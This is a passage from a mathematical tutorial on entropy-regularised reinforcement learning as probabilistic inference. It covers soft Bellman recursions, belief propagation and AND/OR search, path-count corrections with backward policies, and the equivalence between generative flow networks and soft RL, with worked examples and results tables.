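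$$V^\pi=\log Z-\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over samples from $\pi$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $\pi$ makes the sample than $p$ does. It is never negative, because $\log u\le u-1$ for every positive $u$, and so

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)}\le\sum_x\pi(x)\Bigl(\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)}-1\Bigr)\le 1-1=0,$$

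where the sums run over the assignments that $\pi$ can produce. Equality requires $\pi(x)=p(x)$ everywhere. The best value is therefore $\log Z$, and the only policy that reaches it is the one that samples from $p$. This is the identity that Levine's argument gave for trajectories, with the root's soft value now recognisable as the logarithm of a partition function.

Four policies for the chain show the trade between reward and entropy. All figures are natural logarithms, and $\log 25=3.219$.

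| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each variable | 0.896 | 2.079 | 2.975 | 0.244 |
| Always choose 000 | 2.197 | 0 | 2.197 | 1.022 |
| Softmax of the immediate reward | 1.301 | 1.889 | 3.190 | 0.029 |
| Sample from $p$ | 1.387 | 1.831 | 3.219 | 0 |

The policy in the third row chooses each value with probability proportional to $e^{R_n}$ and ignores later rewards. No reward arrives at the first step, so it gives both values of $x_1$ equal probability, although 60% of the total weight is on paths with $x_1=0$. This accounts for 0.020 of the 0.029 divergence. The remaining 0.008 or so comes from $x_2$, and $x_3$ contributes nothing because only the immediate reward is left. The divergence is always the sum of one expected divergence for each step.

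*Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^{1/3})) Time* (Liu and Yin, 2026) uses the same identity to estimate the number of independent sets in a bipartite graph. An independent set is a set of points with no two joined by a line, and a graph is bipartite if its points fall into two sides with lines only between the sides. The paper builds the same tree of prefixes, known in its field as the self-reduction tree. Every policy on the tree gives a lower bound on $\log Z$, and a better policy gives a tighter one. In one example, the graph is a path of five points. The policy decides whether to include the second and the fourth, and the weight counts the ways to complete the set with the other three: 8 if neither is in, 2 if only one is, and 1 if both are. Deciding each of the two points by a fair coin toss has a value of 2.253, which shows that there are at least $e^{2.253}\approx 9.5$ sets, compared with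 the exact number of 13.

### Why the softmax of Q gives the conditional probabilities

To find the best policy, start after the last variable, where no reward remains and the value is 0. Suppose we already know the best value $V(x_{\le n})$ of every prefix of length $n$, and define

$$Q(x_{<n},x_n)=R_n(x_{\le n})+V(x_{\le n}).$$

At step $n$ the task is to pick probabilities $q(a)$ for the $K$ possible values that maximise $\sum_a q(a)[Q(a)-\log q(a)]$. Let $V=\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$ and $\pi(a)=e^{Q(a)-V}$. The numbers $\pi(a)$ are positive and add up to 1. Since $Q(a)=V+\log\pi(a)$, the quantity to maximise is

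$$\sum_a q(a)\bigl[V+\log\pi(a)-\log q(a)\bigr]=V-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The best choice is $q=\pi$, the softmax of the Q-values, and its value is $V$, their log-sum-exp. Repeating the step back to the root gives the soft Bellman equation for the tree:

$$Q(x_{<n},x_n)=R_n(x_{\le n})+\log\sum_{x_{n+1}}e^{Q(x_{\le n},x_{n+1})}.$$

It remains to check that this softmax is the true conditional probability $p(x_n|x_{<n})$. Unrolling the recursion shows that $e^{V(x_{\le n})}$ is a sum over all ways of completing the prefix, where each completion contributes the product of the factors that have not yet paid out. Multiplying by the factors that have already paid gives the total weight of all assignments that begin with $x_{\le n}$. The conditional probability of $x_n$ is that total divided by the corresponding total for $x_{<n}$. The factors that paid out before step $n$ appear in both totals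 and cancel, which leaves

$$p(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\frac{e^{R_n(x_{\le n})}\,e^{V(x_{\le n})}}{e^{V(x_{<n})}}=e^{Q(x_{<n},x_n)-V(x_{<n})}.$$

(The last line of the proof that Buesing and colleagues print subtracts the value of the next step; the subtracted value should be that of the current prefix, as in their statement of the result.)

In the example, the value after two choices is the logarithm of a sum of two entries of $f$. After $x_2=0$ the last reward is $\log 3$ or $\log 1$, so the value is $\log 4$. After $x_2=1$ it is $\log 3$. One step back, the Q-values are sums of logarithms:

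| Prefix | $e^{Q}$ for $x_2=0$ | $e^{Q}$ for $x_2=1$ | $e^{V}$ | Probability of $x_2=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | $3\times4=12$ | $1\times3=3$ | 15 | 0.8 |
| $x_1=1$ | $1\times4=4$ | $2\times3=6$ | 10 | 0.4 |

At the root, $e^V=15+10=25$, and the policy chooses $x_1=0$ with probability 0.6. It produces 000 with probability $0.6\times0.8\times0.75=0.36$, which equals 9/25, as expected.

Working backward also makes the optimisation easier, because each step settles one choice with everything after it already settled. Adjusting all the branching probabilities at once is harder. Liu and Yin point out that the value is not a concave function of these probabilities, so hill-climbing has no general guarantee of reaching the maximum. They give a case with two binary variables, where the only reward is 3 for choosing 1 both times. When all probabilities are one half, the value curves downward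 if one changes only the chance of a 1 at the root, or only the chance of a 1 after a first 1. It curves upward if one raises both and the second rises one and a half times as fast as the first.

After the sweep, running the policy from the root produces independent, exact samples from $p$. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses a sampler of this kind to generate artificial records. It keeps the tables used to compute the partition function and draws an exact sample in one pass back through them. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, show that the soft-optimal policy also samples the target exactly when sampling from a factor graph in a fixed order or writing a sequence one symbol at a time. The samples are exact when only one path leads to each outcome, but generally not when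 several paths lead to the same one.

### The same sums, done fewer times

Belief propagation on the chain, with $x_1$ as the root, begins by summing out $x_3$. The message into $x_2$ is (4, 3), the two row sums of $f$. Multiplying by the other factor and summing out $x_2$ gives the message into $x_1$:

$$3\times4+1\times3=15,\qquad 1\times4+2\times3=10.$$

Their sum is 25. These are the same numbers as in the tree, because $e^V$ after choosing $x_2$ is the message into $x_2$, and likewise for $x_1$.

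The tree recursion, however, computes the value after two choices for each of the four prefixes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and obtains 4, 3, 4 and 3. Belief propagation computes only the 4 and the 3. Written out, the total is

$$Z=\sum_{x_1}\sum_{x_2}f(x_1,x_2)\Bigl[\sum_{x_3}f(x_2,x_3)\Bigr],$$

and the bracket doesn't contain $x_1$. The tree nevertheless recomputes it for each value of $x_1$.

So prefixes that agree on their last variable have the same value and can share one entry. The rewards so far along prefixes 00 and 10 differ, $\log 3$ and $\log 1$, but the rewards still available are the same because both prefixes have $x_2=0$. Merging such prefixes reduces the tree's 15 nodes, counting the empty prefix, to 6 states: the start, two values of $x_1$, two values of $x_2$ and a common end. An outcome is still the whole sequence of choices, so only one path leads to each outcome even though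 several prefixes now share a state.

Belief propagation is therefore the tree recursion with equal subtrees merged. *The Relationship Between AND/OR Search and Variable Elimination* (Mateescu and Dechter, 2012) proves a version of this for graphical models in general. It compares a depth-first search, which works down from the root and stores the value of each subproblem it finishes, with variable elimination, which sums out one variable at a time from the last to the first. If both use the same variable order and no factor is zero, they visit the same merged graph and perform the same calculations in a different sequence. Zeros make a difference because the search can skip everything below a prefix whose weight is already zero.

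One of their examples has five yes/no variables and factors on up to three of them. The full tree would have 62 branches, while the merged graph has 30. Each layer of merged nodes corresponds to one message, with one node for each entry. For instance, summing out the last variable produces a message with four entries, which are stored at the four nodes in the layer just above that variable.

The reward rule also has an older counterpart in inference, *Bucket elimination* (Dechter, 2013). This algorithm assigns each variable a "bucket" and puts every factor in the bucket of its last variable, just as the tree gives each factor as a reward at its last variable. It goes through the buckets from last to first, multiplying the functions in each one, summing out the bucket's variable and passing the result, a message, to an earlier bucket. On the three-variable chain, the max-product version gives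 messages (3, 2) and (9, 4), and the best assignment has weight 9. *A Unified View of Algorithms for Path Planning Using Probabilistic Inference* (Palmieri, Pattipati and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a whole MDP with known transitions. It uses one factor graph and obtains sum-product, max-product, ordinary dynamic programming and reward-plus-entropy planning by changing the message rule in a few of the graph's blocks.

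### What merging saves

Buesing and colleagues tested their approximate search on chains of ten variables with five values each. Each chain has 19 factors, one on every variable and one between each pair of neighbours. They used chains of this size because belief propagation gives the exact answer for comparison.

| Method | Items handled | Factor values looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh each assignment separately | 9,765,625 assignments | 185,546,875 |
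| Tree recursion, each prefix once | 12,207,031 prefixes | 24,414,055 |
| Tree recursion with merging | 47 states | 275 |

The tree takes less computation than the naive method because assignments with a common prefix share that prefix's factors, but it still has $K^N$ leaves. The merged version has $K$ states at each step except the last, about $NK$ in all. It sums one $K\times K$ table at each step, so its computation grows as $NK^2$. A chain of twenty variables with five values each has about 95 trillion assignments, and the merged recursion would look up 575 factor values.

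A prefix's value depends only on factors whose rewards have not yet been received, so an earlier variable can affect it only by sharing a factor with a later variable. We call such variables pending. Two prefixes of the same length that agree on all pending variables have the same value and can be merged. Weber and colleagues likewise drop from the state any variable that no future reward or choice depends on, and Mateescu and Dechter call the pending variables the context.

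When a chain is visited from end to end, only the latest variable is pending at each step. If at most $w$ variables are pending at any step, a step can have up to $K^w$ different values, so the amount of computation depends mainly on $w$ rather than on the number of variables $N$. Mateescu and Dechter bound the size of the merged graph by a constant times $N K^w$.

Merging prefixes by their pending variables may miss some equalities, because two subtrees can be identical for other reasons. Suppose one factor joins ten yes/no variables but depends only on how many are "yes". All ten remain pending until the end, yet prefixes of the same length with the same number of "yes" values have the same value, so each step has at most eleven different values. A person who knows this can replace the prefix with the count. Finding every such equality automatically takes a lot of computation, as Mateescu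 and Dechter note, but the pending variables can be read off the factor graph before any calculation starts.

### Orders that prevent merging

The order of the variables does not affect the answer, but it determines how many variables are pending. In the three-variable chain, suppose we choose $x_1$, then $x_3$, then $x_2$. All the reward comes at the last step, from both factors together. After two choices, both $x_1$ and $x_3$ are pending, so no prefixes can be merged under the rule. The four prefixes have $e^V$ equal to 10, 5, 5 and 5, which again add up to 25. Three of them tie only because of the particular numbers in $f$.

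The effect is large in longer chains. Suppose we choose the odd-numbered variables of the ten-variable chain before the even-numbered ones. Each odd-numbered variable stays pending until its neighbours have values, so after five choices there are $5^5=3{,}125$ different states, as many as in the unmerged tree. The even-numbered choices then release the pending variables one at a time. The merged graph has 4,687 states in total, compared with 47 in the natural order.

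Belief propagation avoids this problem because it passes messages along the links of the factor graph, regardless of how the variables are numbered. It can also draw samples in the awkward order. One runs belief propagation, samples the next variable from its marginal, fixes that value as evidence and repeats. Buesing and colleagues used this procedure as one of their baselines, and it is exact on a chain in any order. A sample of ten choices takes ten runs and visits only ten prefixes, so the 4,687 values don't have to be stored. A bad order therefore makes the full table of soft values large, but each entry is still easy to compute.

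On graphs that are not trees, the order can matter even for the best exact method. Dechter gives a network of six variables in which one order produces messages that depend on at most two variables, while the reverse order produces one that depends on three. With ten values per variable, the largest message in the reverse order is a table of 1,000 numbers instead of 100.

No order helps if a single factor depends on all the variables and has no simplifying structure, as when a scientific simulator scores only complete configurations. Every variable stays pending until the end, all the reward arrives at the last step, and an exact sweep must visit all $K^N$ leaves. Belief propagation has the same problem, because its message from that factor sums over all combinations of the other variables.

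Branching factor graphs cause a milder difficulty for a single sequence of decisions, even though belief propagation on them is exact and takes little computation. The sequence has to finish one branch before it starts another, and the variables where unfinished branches attach remain pending. *Mixtures of Deterministic-Probabilistic Networks and their AND/OR Search Space* (2012) compares the two methods on balanced trees with $n$ variables. The number of pending variables in a single sequence grows as $\log n$, so the number of merged states grows as a power of $n$, while belief propagation needs messages over only one variable.

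The remedy is to let the decision process split into independent parts. After one chooses $x_2$ in the three-variable chain, $x_1$ and $x_3$ no longer affect each other, so one can sum them out separately and multiply the results. This gives $4\times4=16$ for $x_2=0$ and $3\times3=9$ for $x_2=1$, which add up to 25. Mateescu and Dechter build such splits into their search graph as "AND" nodes, where all the branches must be solved, alongside the usual "OR" nodes, where one value must be chosen. An ordinary MDP has no AND nodes, because an agent is in one state at a time. Buesing and colleagues suggested checking for such independent parts as a future improvement to their method.

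### The partition function of a state

The recursion also applies to decision problems that did not start out as factor graphs. Rahme and Adams (2019), in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, define a partition function for every state of an MDP, by summing the exponentiated rewards of all the trajectories that start there. Let $s'$ be the state that action $a$ leads to. If transitions are deterministic, then

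$$Z(s)=\sum_a e^{r(s,a)/\alpha+\mu}\,Z(s'),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{r(s,a)/\alpha+\mu}\,Z(s')}{Z(s)}.$$

The number $\mu$ is zero or negative. A negative $\mu$ penalises each step, so shorter trajectories get more weight than longer ones with the same reward. When $\mu=0$, $Z(s)$ is the summed backward message and $\alpha \log Z(s)$ is the soft value. The equation is linear in $Z$, like the recursion for the raw messages.

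Rahme and Adams illustrate the policy with a tree in which an agent first chooses one of three branches. The first branch has two leaves worth 1 each, the second has one leaf worth 1, and the third has one leaf worth 0. At $\alpha=1$ and $\mu=0$ the branches have weights $2e$, $e$ and 1, and the agent picks them with probabilities of about 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11. At very low temperatures the probabilities approach 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The agent favors the first branch over the second because the sum counts both of its leaves, whereas a rule based only on expected reward would not distinguish the two branches.

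The linear form is useful when the states contain loops, because there are then no leaves from which a single sweep could cover everything. Suppose a state has two actions with reward 0, one that ends the episode, with $Z=1$ at the end, and one that returns to the same state. With $\mu=-1$ the equation is

$$Z=e^{-1}Z+e^{-1},$$

so $Z=0.582$, and the agent ends the episode with probability 0.632 at each step. For many states, one solves a system of linear equations or repeats the backup until the numbers settle. Rahme and Adams show that $\mu<-\log d$ is enough to keep the sum finite, where $d$ is the largest number of actions in any state. The number of trajectories grows at most by a factor of $d$ per step, and the penalty then shrinks their weights faster than that.

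Their value function differs from the soft value. They define $V$ as the derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to the inverse temperature $1/\alpha$, which is the policy's expected reward without its entropy. In the three-variable chain, $V$ is 1.387, while the soft value of the root is 3.219.

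## When several paths lead to the same outcome

In the trees of the previous section, only one path led to each outcome, so a path and its outcome had the same probability. In many construction problems, several paths lead to the same outcome. For example, a program that builds molecules from fragments can often add the same fragments in different orders and produce the same molecule. If only the finished molecule matters, the soft-optimal policy samples from the wrong distribution.

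### One share for every path

Deleu and colleagues illustrate the error with a small molecule-building problem. From the start $s_0$ the agent moves to $s_1$ or $s_2$. From $s_1$ it can reach the outcomes $x_3$ and $x_4$, and from $s_2$ it can reach $x_4$ and $x_5$. The only reward is $-E(x)$ at the end, where $E(x)$ is the energy of the outcome. The goal is to sample each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)/\alpha}$. If all three energies are zero, each outcome should have probability 1/3.

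Every outcome then has weight 1, so the summed messages are 2 at $s_1$, 2 at $s_2$ and 4 at the start. The agent chooses each action with probability 1/2 at both moves, so each of the four paths has probability 1/4. Two paths end at $x_4$, which therefore has probability 1/2, and the other two outcomes have probability 1/4 each.

The policy gives trajectories the correct probabilities, since four paths with equal rewards should be equally likely. But an outcome's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it, so it is proportional to $n(x)\,e^{-E(x)/\alpha}$, where $n(x)$ is the number of paths to outcome $x$. Doubling the number of paths therefore has the same effect on an outcome's probability as adding $\alpha\log 2$ to its reward.

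The bias can be very large in larger problems. If an agent builds words by adding letters at either end, it can build a word of ten different letters in $2^9=512$ orders but a one-letter word in only one. With equal rewards, the long word would be 512 times as probable as the one-letter word. An agent that builds a network one link at a time can add $k$ links in $k!$ orders, which is about 3.6 million for ten links.

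### Correcting the reward

The correction divides the weight of each outcome among the paths that lead to it. It uses a backward policy $P_B(s\mid s')$, which gives probabilities over the parents of each state $s'$, meaning the states from which one step leads to $s'$. Following this policy back from an outcome always leads to the start, so the probabilities of all the paths to that outcome add up to 1. The correction adds $\alpha\log P_B(s\mid s')$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$.

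In the example only $x_4$ has two parents, and we can give each of them probability 1/2. This adds $\alpha\log\tfrac12$ to the reward for the steps from $s_1$ and $s_2$ to $x_4$, which halves their weight. The messages at $s_1$ and $s_2$ become $1+0.5=1.5$, and the message at the start becomes 3. The agent still moves to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 1/2 each, but from $s_1$ it now goes to $x_3$ with probability $1/1.5=2/3$ and to $x_4$ with probability 1/3. The probability of reaching $x_3$ is therefore $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13$. The agent reaches $x_4$ with probability $\tfrac16$ through each parent, for a total of $\tfrac13$, and $x_5$ with the remaining probability of $\tfrac13$.

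Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, proved that this works in general when the reward comes only at the end. Deleu and colleagues extended the theorem to rewards along the way. Suppose that moves are deterministic, that no path returns to an earlier state, and that the total reward of every trajectory ending at $x$ is

$$-E(x)+\alpha\sum_t\log P_B(s_t\mid s_{t+1}).$$

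Then the soft-optimal policy reaches $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)/\alpha}$, whatever the backward policy.

The proof multiplies the policy's probabilities along a path. Each factor is $e^{(Q-V)/\alpha}$, and $Q$ is the reward plus the next state's value, so all the values in between cancel. What remains is the exponential of the total reward minus $V(s_0)$, divided by $\alpha$. Summing over the paths to $x$ gives

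$$\pi(x)=e^{(-E(x)-V(s_0))/\alpha}\sum_{\text{paths to }x}\ \prod_t P_B(s_t\mid s_{t+1})=\frac{e^{-E(x)/\alpha}}{e^{V(s_0)/\alpha}},$$

because the sum over paths is 1. On a tree every state has a single parent, so $P_B=1$, its logarithm is 0 and the correction vanishes.

Tiapkin and colleagues warn that leaving the factor $\alpha$ out of the correction biases the policy at any temperature other than 1. In the example, adding $\log\tfrac12$ instead of $\alpha\log\tfrac12$ gives $x_4$ a probability of 0.41 at $\alpha=2$ and 0.20 at $\alpha=0.5$.

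The choice of backward policy changes how often the agent takes each path, but not the probability of each outcome. If the backward policy at $x_4$ assigns 3/4 to $s_1$ and 1/4 to $s_2$, the messages at $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 1.75 and 1.25, and the agent starts with $s_1$ 58% of the time. Each outcome still has probability 1/3. The usual backward policy is uniform over parents. Another is $P_B(s\mid s')=n(s)/n(s')$, where $n(s)$ counts the paths from the start to $s$. Every path to $x$ then gets the same share, $1/n(x)$, so the correction divides each outcome's weight by its number of paths. According to *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues, 2024), this choice gives the trajectories the highest possible entropy. When the paths can't be counted directly, $\log n(s)$ can be learned as a second soft value function on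 the reversed problem.

The choice of backward policy also affects how far an imperfect policy's value falls below $\log Z$. At $\alpha=1$ the shortfall is a KL divergence, as on a tree, and Tiapkin and colleagues show that here it is the divergence between the policy's distribution over trajectories and the ideal one. This is at least as large as the divergence between the outcome distributions. For the coin-tossing policy from the start of the example, the outcome divergence is 0.059. With a uniform backward policy, its value falls short of $\log 3$ by the same amount. With the 3/4–1/4 split the shortfall is 0.131, because the policy doesn't use the two paths to $x_4$ in those proportions. A small shortfall therefore guarantees nearly correct outcomes, but a large one can come from a harmless difference in how the agent builds them.

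### Generative flow networks

A separate line of research started from the multiple-path problem and reached the same result. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) in 2021 to find varied molecules that bind to a target protein. A GFlowNet is a policy that builds an object step by step and is trained to make the probability of each finished object proportional to a given positive weight.

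The method treats probability like water in a network of pipes. Water enters at the start, each possible step is a pipe, and each outcome drains an amount equal to its weight $e^{-E(x)/\alpha}$. At every state in between, the inflow must equal the outflow:

$$\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{parents}(s')}F(s\to s')=\sum_{s''\,\in\,\text{children}(s')}F(s'\to s'').$$

In each state, the policy chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the flow leaving the state. Because the flow into each intermediate state equals the flow out, the agent ends at each outcome with probability proportional to the flow that ends there.

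In the molecule example, 3 units enter, 1.5 pass through each of $s_1$ and $s_2$, and 1 drains at each outcome. These are the corrected messages. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that this always holds at $\alpha=1$ for a fixed backward policy, and Deleu and colleagues write it for any temperature:

$$V(s)=\alpha\log F(s),\qquad Q(s,s')=\alpha\log F(s\to s').$$

Here $F(s)$ is the total flow through $s$, and each action is named by the state it leads to. The uncorrected messages do not form a flow, because the messages at $s_1$ and $s_2$ each include the whole weight of $x_4$.

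According to the first papers on GFlowNets, these models coincide with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning only on trees. Tiapkin and colleagues showed that the two also coincide on other directed acyclic graphs if suitable rewards are added to the intermediate steps.

He, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks*, found a connection to ordinary reinforcement learning with no entropy term. They compute flows by a backward sweep,

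$$F(s)=\sum_{s'}P_B(s\mid s')\,F(s'),$$

and compare it with the expected reward of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. On a tree the two agree at the start once we multiply the weight of each outcome by the number of available actions at every step on the way to it. In the earlier example with four end points the multiplier is 4, which turns the averaged root message of 0.45 into the summed one of 1.8. Where paths merge, the result needs a uniform backward policy and a multiplier that comes out the same along every path to a state, which many problems do not satisfy.

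### The same losses under two names

A neural network can learn flows by reducing its violations of a balance condition. The simplest, detailed balance, concerns a single step:

$$F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s)=F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s'),$$

where $P_F$ is the policy that builds the object. If we take logarithms and multiply by $\alpha$, the left side becomes $Q(s,s')$ and the right side becomes $V(s')+r(s,s')$, since the corrected reward for the step is $\alpha\log P_B(s\mid s')$. Detailed balance is therefore the soft Bellman equation. Deleu and colleagues prove that the loss of soft Q-learning, which trains a Q-function toward the soft Bellman backup, is exactly $\alpha^2$ times the detailed balance loss.

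Subtrajectory balance applies the same condition to several consecutive steps. Its loss matches, again up to the factor $\alpha^2$, that of path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy and a value function to agree over stretches of a trajectory. When the stretch is a whole trajectory, GFlowNet researchers call the condition trajectory balance, and the network learns a single number for $\log Z$ instead of the flow through each state. Tiapkin and colleagues add that, on trajectories sampled from the current policy, the gradient of this loss with respect to the policy is on average twice the gradient of the negated soft value. The learned $\log Z$ then acts as a baseline, a constant subtracted from returns to reduce noise.

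These results explain why GFlowNet losses compare logarithms of flows. Earlier papers had justified the logarithms only by numerical convenience, but the soft Bellman equation requires them.

### Tests on three sampling problems

Deleu and colleagues tested whether the matching losses also behave alike in training. They gave all the reinforcement learning methods the corrected reward, so the experiments compare algorithms but do not measure what happens without the correction. They included soft actor-critic, a popular maximum-entropy method with no GFlowNet counterpart.

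The first task used factor graphs with six variables of five values each, in four layouts. The agent could assign the variables in any order, so each of the 15,625 outcomes could be reached by $6!=720$ paths. Averaged over 20 random seeds, trajectory balance and path consistency learning performed similarly and came closest to the target distribution. Detailed balance and soft Q-learning also performed similarly to each other, and soft actor-critic did no better than these two.

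The second task was to sample Bayesian networks, diagrams showing which variables directly influence others, in proportion to how well they explain 100 observations of five variables. The agent adds one arrow at a time and may stop at any point, so the number of paths leading to a network varies. The matching pairs again behaved alike over 20 seeds, while soft actor-critic was significantly worse, mainly because its training was unstable.

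The third task was to sample evolutionary trees for 27 to 50 species, with trees that need fewer mutations being more probable. The agent repeatedly joins two groups of species. For four species, it can build a tree that pairs them two and two in two orders, but a tree that adds one species at a time in only one. Even the smallest dataset has about $3\times10^{33}$ possible trees, so nobody can compute the target distribution in full. The table gives the correlation between the log-probability of a tree under the learned policy and the negative energy of the tree, on 1,000 random trees:

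| Dataset | Trajectory balance | Path consistency | Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 0.780 | 0.740 | 0.914 | 0.870 | 0.600 |
| DS2 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0.702 |
| DS3 | 0.583 | 0.614 | 0.865 | 0.847 | 0.633 |
| DS4 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.897 | 0.932 |
| DS5 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.963 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| DS6 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.802 |

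The correlations of equivalent methods never differ by more than 0.045, whereas detailed balance beats trajectory balance by 0.28 on DS3. How much of a path a loss covers matters more here than the field it came from. But a high correlation does not prove that the policy samples correctly, because a policy that sampled in proportion to the square of the target would also have a correlation of 1.

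### When every outcome has the same number of paths

The factor graph task didn't need the correction, because exactly $n!$ paths lead to each complete assignment of $n$ variables. The uncorrected policy therefore multiplies every weight by $n!$, which cancels when we normalise. Deleu and colleagues treat this as a special case, like the tree, and recommend correcting the reward anyway.

One reason to follow this advice is that the soft value changes even when the policy does not. The three-variable chain of the previous section has $Z=25$. If the agent may choose the variables in any order, the uncorrected message at the root is $6\times25=150$, and its logarithm, 5.011, overestimates $\log Z=3.219$ by $\log 6$.

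### Why early comparisons went badly

The 2021 paper that introduced GFlowNets reported poor results for reinforcement learning on these tasks. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute these results to its setup, which gave no reward for intermediate steps and used an entropy weight other than 1. They ran a variant of deep soft Q-learning with the corrected rewards. On grid problems, it learned faster than the detailed, trajectory and subtrajectory balance losses when all methods used a uniform backward policy. On a molecule task with about $10^{16}$ states, it matched the target distribution better than detailed or trajectory balance and about as well as subtrajectory balance. It also found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of the three.

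*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) did the same for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy directly and reuses each batch of samples for several rounds of updates. This reuse is a problem in the corrected setting because the entropy part of the return depends on the policy and goes out of date as soon as the policy changes. The paper's version adds a KL term with weight 1, which replaces the old policy's entropy at each step with the current policy's. Dropping the term made little difference with 4 rounds per batch but gave worse final results with 16 or 32. The corrected version matched or beat the balance losses on all the benchmarks, including molecule generation. One likely reason is that trajectory balance trains inefficiently until its estimate of $\log Z$ is accurate, whereas PPO only needs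 the return of its current policy.

### Learning the backward policy

*Generative Flow Networks* (2025) argues that the equivalence does not make GFlowNets redundant, because it requires a fixed backward policy. A GFlowNet can learn this policy along with the forward one, which in reinforcement learning would mean changing the rewards during training.

Gritsaev and colleagues alternate between two steps. The first adjusts the backward policy to make the trajectories the agent has just sampled more probable. The second improves the agent under the resulting rewards, using any soft reinforcement learning or GFlowNet method. In their experiments, this sped up convergence in complex environments, most clearly in those with little regular structure.

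A learned backward policy matters most when an agent can return to earlier states. Suppose the start leads to $a$, $a$ leads to $b$, and from $b$ the agent can stop, with weight 1, or go back to $a$. Without a correction, there are infinitely many paths of weight 1, and the message $F$ at $b$ would have to satisfy the impossible equation $F=1+F$. The parents of $a$ are the start and $b$, so a uniform backward policy at $a$ gives each probability 1/2. The equation becomes $F=1+\tfrac12F$, so $F=2$, and the agent stops with probability 1/2 each time it reaches $b$.

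Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments*, proved that the equivalence with soft reinforcement learning still holds when there are such loops. The flow through a state then measures the expected number of visits, which is 2 for both $a$ and $b$, rather than the probability of a visit. The average trajectory length is the sum of the flows through all states divided by the total flow that exits. With a fixed backward policy, trajectories can become impractically long. On a four-dimensional grid with 20 positions per side, their average length was several orders of magnitude greater than on a $7\times7$ grid.

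Morozov and colleagues learned the backward policy and penalised the total flow. On permutations of 20 elements, with detailed balance and a weak penalty, trajectories averaged 7.6 steps and the distribution of the number of elements left in place had an error of 0.017. A penalty 100 times as strong cut the average to 3.2 steps but raised the error to 0.041.

### Outcomes that the agent cannot fully control

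All these equivalences assume that the agent's action determines the next state. If transitions are random, there may be no policy that reaches each outcome with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose action $a$ leads to outcome $x$ or $y$ with probability 1/2 each, and action $b$ always leads to $y$. If $x$ has weight 3 and $y$ has weight 1, the policy should reach $x$ 75% of the time, but no policy can do so more than 50% of the time.

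With the weights reversed, choosing $a$ half the time still gives the right outcomes, but we can no longer choose the backward policy freely. One unit of flow reaches $x$ through $a$, so one unit must also reach $y$ through $a$, and the other two units that reach $y$ come through $b$. The backward policy at $y$ must therefore assign probability 1/3 to $a$, and a uniform policy would be inconsistent with the environment. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) established both limits in general.

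*Stochastic Generative Flow Networks* (2023) splits each step into the agent's choice and the environment's random move, and trains a model of the environment along with the policy. *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2023) explains that this method samples correctly if it satisfies its balance conditions, but the first example shows that satisfying them may be impossible. That paper proposes a different objective for which an optimal policy always exists, but according to Deleu and colleagues the guarantee covers only trees, where no correction is necessary. Deleu and colleagues saw no consensus on the general case in 2024, and the later extensions to loops, random-policy evaluation and PPO all keep deterministic moves. Requiring deterministic moves is usually a mild restriction for sampling problems, since whoever sets up the problem also designs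 the construction steps.

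## Choosing the backward recursion when transitions are random

In most decision problems, chance partly determines what follows each action. The backward recursion can average over this randomness in more than one way. The choice doesn't matter when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random it can change which action is recommended.

### Conditioning on good luck

Exact inference in the model with optimality variables gives, at a temperature of 1,

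$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[e^{V(s')}\bigr].$$

Suppose an agent can take a sure −3 or a gamble with no immediate reward. With probability 0.1 the gamble leads to a state with value 0, and otherwise to a state with value −10. Its Q-value is

$$\log\bigl(0.1\,e^{0}+0.9\,e^{-10}\bigr)=-2.30,$$

which beats −3, although the gamble costs 9 on average. The bad outcome adds only 0.00004 to a sum of 0.1. The soft policy gambles with probability 0.67.

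The calculation contains no error. It finds which actions are likely given that every optimality variable came out "yes", and a "yes" is evidence about luck as well as about actions. By Bayes' rule, an agent that gambled and got "yes" was lucky with probability

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\,e^{-10}}=0.9996,$$

up from 0.1 before the evidence. Levine points out that conditioning on success changes the transition probabilities and the start state along with the actions. But an agent that copies the inferred actions faces the original odds.

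The identity that gave the best policy on a tree also applies to chance:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{V}]=\max_q\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_q[V]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\bigr\}.$$

The exact recursion therefore gives the value for an agent that could choose the transition probabilities $q$, with the KL divergence from the real probabilities $p$ subtracted from its reward. In the gamble, raising the chance of luck from 0.1 to 0.9996 gives a KL divergence of 2.298 and an expected penalty of 0.004, so the value is −2.302.

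Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse:

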